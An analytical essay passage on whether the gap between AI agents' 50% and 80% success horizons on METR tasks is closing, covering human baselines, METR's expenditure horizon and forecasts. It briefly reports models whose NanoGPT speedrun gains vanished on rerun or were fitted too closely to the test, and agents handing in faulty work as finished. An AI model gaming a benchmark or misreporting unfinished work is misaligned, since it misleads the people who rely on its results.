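Another way to measure the reliability gap is by the time between the first model that completes a certain kind of task half the time and the first that does so 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 289 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a difference of 10.7 times, or 3.4 doublings. If horizons double every four months, which is roughly METR's estimate of the rate since 2023, the 80% horizon should reach 289 minutes about 14 months after the 50% horizon did.

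Other models have a shorter delay. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, compared with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, which makes the delay about 10 months. Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and Naam puts its 80% horizon at four hours, so its delay is at least about eight months.

The same calculation gives the delay for higher success rates, if METR's fitted curve holds that far. The last column uses Ord's constant hazard rate instead of METR's curve.

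| Success rate | Delay with Opus 4.5's curve | Delay with GPT-5's curve | Delay with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 22 months | 16 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 45 months | 33 months | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 68 months | 49 months | 38 months |

The lower rows are extrapolations, and they differ by years depending on the curve. But on all three curves, agents need at least two more years to reach 99% success on a task they now complete half the time.

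These delays assume that the ratio between the two horizons stays the same, so both grow without converging. Suppose both of Opus 4.5's horizons grow tenfold. Its success rate on a half-hour task would rise from 79% to 94%, and someone who keeps giving it that task would see about two thirds fewer failures. But its 80% horizon would still be about a tenth of its 50% horizon. Someone who gives each new model longer tasks, at the limit of what it can do, would see it fail as often as before.

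So far, the ratio appears roughly constant rather than shrinking. A reader's comment on the forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* lists the ratios for OpenAI's models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They range from 4.3 to 6.8 with no clear trend, although the horizons grew greatly.

The delay can shrink even if the ratio doesn't, because users wait less when horizons double faster. At a ratio of 5.5, the delay is about 16 months if horizons double every 196 days, the long-run rate given by METR (2026), and about 10 months if they double every four months. If progress slowed again, the delay would grow.

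The ratio is hard to measure because it depends on the slope of each model's curve, which is uncertain. Using a single slope for all models predicted METR's results best, but it gives every model the same ratio, so it can't show whether the gap is closing.

Equal ratios may also represent unequal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to relate the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily for shorter and longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Opus 4.5's gap covers almost exactly the harder of these two ranges. Its 80% horizon is also close to the flat part of the curve, where a small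 change in success rate would move the horizon a long way.

### Comparing AI with people

A fixed threshold such as 80% is easy to apply but isn't based on what people achieve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with the people who attempted METR's tasks. According to METR's fitted curve, those people had a 50% horizon of only 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's, and would succeed at about 22% of 16-hour tasks. The post argues that if people fail most long tasks, it makes little sense to require AI to complete 50% or 80% of them before calling it human-level.

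The post therefore looks for the task length at which the two curves cross. If h and b are the 50% horizon and slope for the AI, and H and B are those for people, the crossing point t is given by

log t = (b × log h − B × log H) / (b − B)

GPT-5 was more reliable than people on tasks shorter than about 4.5 hours and less reliable on longer ones. For Opus 4.5, the calculated task length at which people become more reliable was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. According to the post, this figure should not be taken literally, because the slope of the model's reliability curve had come so close to the human slope that the formula divided by almost zero.

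The human data are also weak, because METR thinks the people were poorly motivated to finish long tasks. If better-motivated people succeeded at half of the 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5's crossing point would fall from 800,000 years to 36 minutes. The measure is not ready for use, because it depends too heavily on assumptions about people's motivation.

A model can also score better on this measure by becoming less reliable. Opus 4.5 had a flatter slope than earlier models but was slightly worse at short tasks. Failing more easy tasks flattens a model's curve, which can move the crossing point further out.

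Still, a wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons doesn't by itself show that AI is less reliable than people. On the same fitted curve, people's 80% horizon is about eight minutes, a twelfth of their 50% horizon, which is a wider gap than Opus 4.5's.

A better comparison between people and AI agents would pay the people well for success and give them the background knowledge an employee would have. It would also count giving up separately from handing in bad work. Even at the same success rate, an agent that submits a faulty program as finished costs the employer more than a person who abandons the task after two days, because the employer may not know the program is faulty.

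### The expenditure horizon

In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure based on money, the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person below that budget and worse value above it.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that a further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then had six models start from the March 2026 record, each with up to $10,000 for computation.

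GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make gains, but these disappeared when METR ran the final programs again, so both models had an expenditure horizon of zero. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a real gain of about 1%, while Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300 and a real gain of about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's, mainly because some of the changes were too closely fitted to this one test. The published horizons don't account for this.

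The dollar figures also depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people needed only $1,000 to achieve a 1% improvement, but $14,400 if they needed $10,000. METR thinks comparisons between models are more robust than the figures themselves. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study left out several newer models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

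The expenditure horizon measures value for money, not reliability. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, and most could fail at little expense because a program timed each one. In a law firm, a lawyer would have to read every failed draft. To show whether the reliability gap is closing, the measure would have to include the cost of human checking and of the errors people miss.

### Counting failures in use

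Driverless cars offer another approach. Researchers can count their crashes per million miles at each level of severity and compare the rates with those of human drivers on similar roads. Rare disasters still take a long time to measure. Somewhat more than one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so by the 3/n rule, a driverless fleet would need to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. Minor crashes are much more common, so researchers can measure their rate sooner.

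AI agents have no standard unit of work comparable to a mile of driving. A thousand tasks may mean a thousand spelling corrections or a thousand insurance decisions, and a company can lower its failure rate by giving its agents easier work, just as a car company can by choosing quiet roads. Agents' errors can also be harder to detect than crashes, since a wrong figure in a report may go unnoticed for years. A useful failure rate would therefore have to cover one kind of work at a time, and experts would have to audit a random sample of results that staff had already accepted.

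Internal data from AI companies come closest to this. Naam finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools, which may not be the agent's fault. Since OpenAI's agents complete about half of two-hour tasks, their 50% horizon is at least seven times their 80% horizon, a wider gap than GPT-5's in METR's tests.

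That gap may be growing. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded 23% of the time on tasks of two to four hours. In October, they succeeded 35% of the time on tasks of four to eight hours, so the length of task they could do at that level of success had more than doubled in seven months. But by Naam's account, the length of task agents can complete 80% of the time has grown much more slowly. If both findings are right, agents are improving faster on work they usually fail than on work they usually complete. The two findings cover different periods, though, and Naam's figure depends on his adjustment.

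### When agents might do eight hours of work at 80% success

Forecasts of this milestone depend on which evidence they extrapolate from. Naam calculates that projections of METR's trend put the 80% horizon at 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google. The projected horizon is between six and nine hours, so agents may be reaching the milestone now on tidy benchmark tasks.

The agents have much further to go on real work. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings. At four months per doubling, OpenAI's agents would reach eight hours in the middle of 2028, or later if Naam is right about the slower growth.

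OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks suggest an earlier date. The odds of success on tasks of four to eight hours grew 3.6-fold in seven months. If they keep growing at that rate, agents will complete 80% of such tasks by about September 2027 and 99% by early 2029. This forecast is slightly optimistic for the milestone because most tasks in the group take less than eight hours. Two forecasts based on OpenAI's work differ by most of a year because one starts from tasks that agents usually complete and the other from tasks they usually fail.

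*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* made the bolder forecast that AI would be more reliable than METR's human testers at every task length by September 2026. With a stronger human baseline of 80% success on 16-hour tasks, the date moved only to April 2027. The forecast relies on a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date, and by the post's own account, the evidence for this shape changes with the choice of models. Opus 4.5 had practically caught up with the testers by the end of 2025, well ahead of the forecast. But that result depended on a flatter curve and a weak human baseline, so it is little help in predicting when a company could leave an agent unsupervised.

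### Results that would count

No single measurement is enough to show that the gap is closing, because most can improve without models becoming more reliable. For example, the ratio of the two horizons falls if a model gets worse at long tasks, and errors in finished work fall if staff spend longer checking it. The evidence would be convincing if several of the measurements below improved together for models from more than one developer.

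| What to measure | Result if the gap is closing | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on a fixed set of sound, unpublished tasks, over thousands of runs | New models remove most of the remaining failures, including those on easy tasks | New models do better on hard tasks but fail easy ones as often as before |
| The 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon | The ratio falls well below five while both horizons grow | The ratio stays near five or rises |
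| Tasks that an agent completes on some runs but not others | They become rarer because the agent now completes them every time | They remain as common, or become rarer because the agent now always fails |
| Serious errors in a random sample of accepted work of one kind | Errors fall while staff spend less time checking | Errors fall only when staff check more |
| Faulty work handed in as finished, by agents and by well-paid people with the same background knowledge | Agents hand in no more than people do, even on long tasks | Agents complete as many tasks as people but hand in more faulty work |
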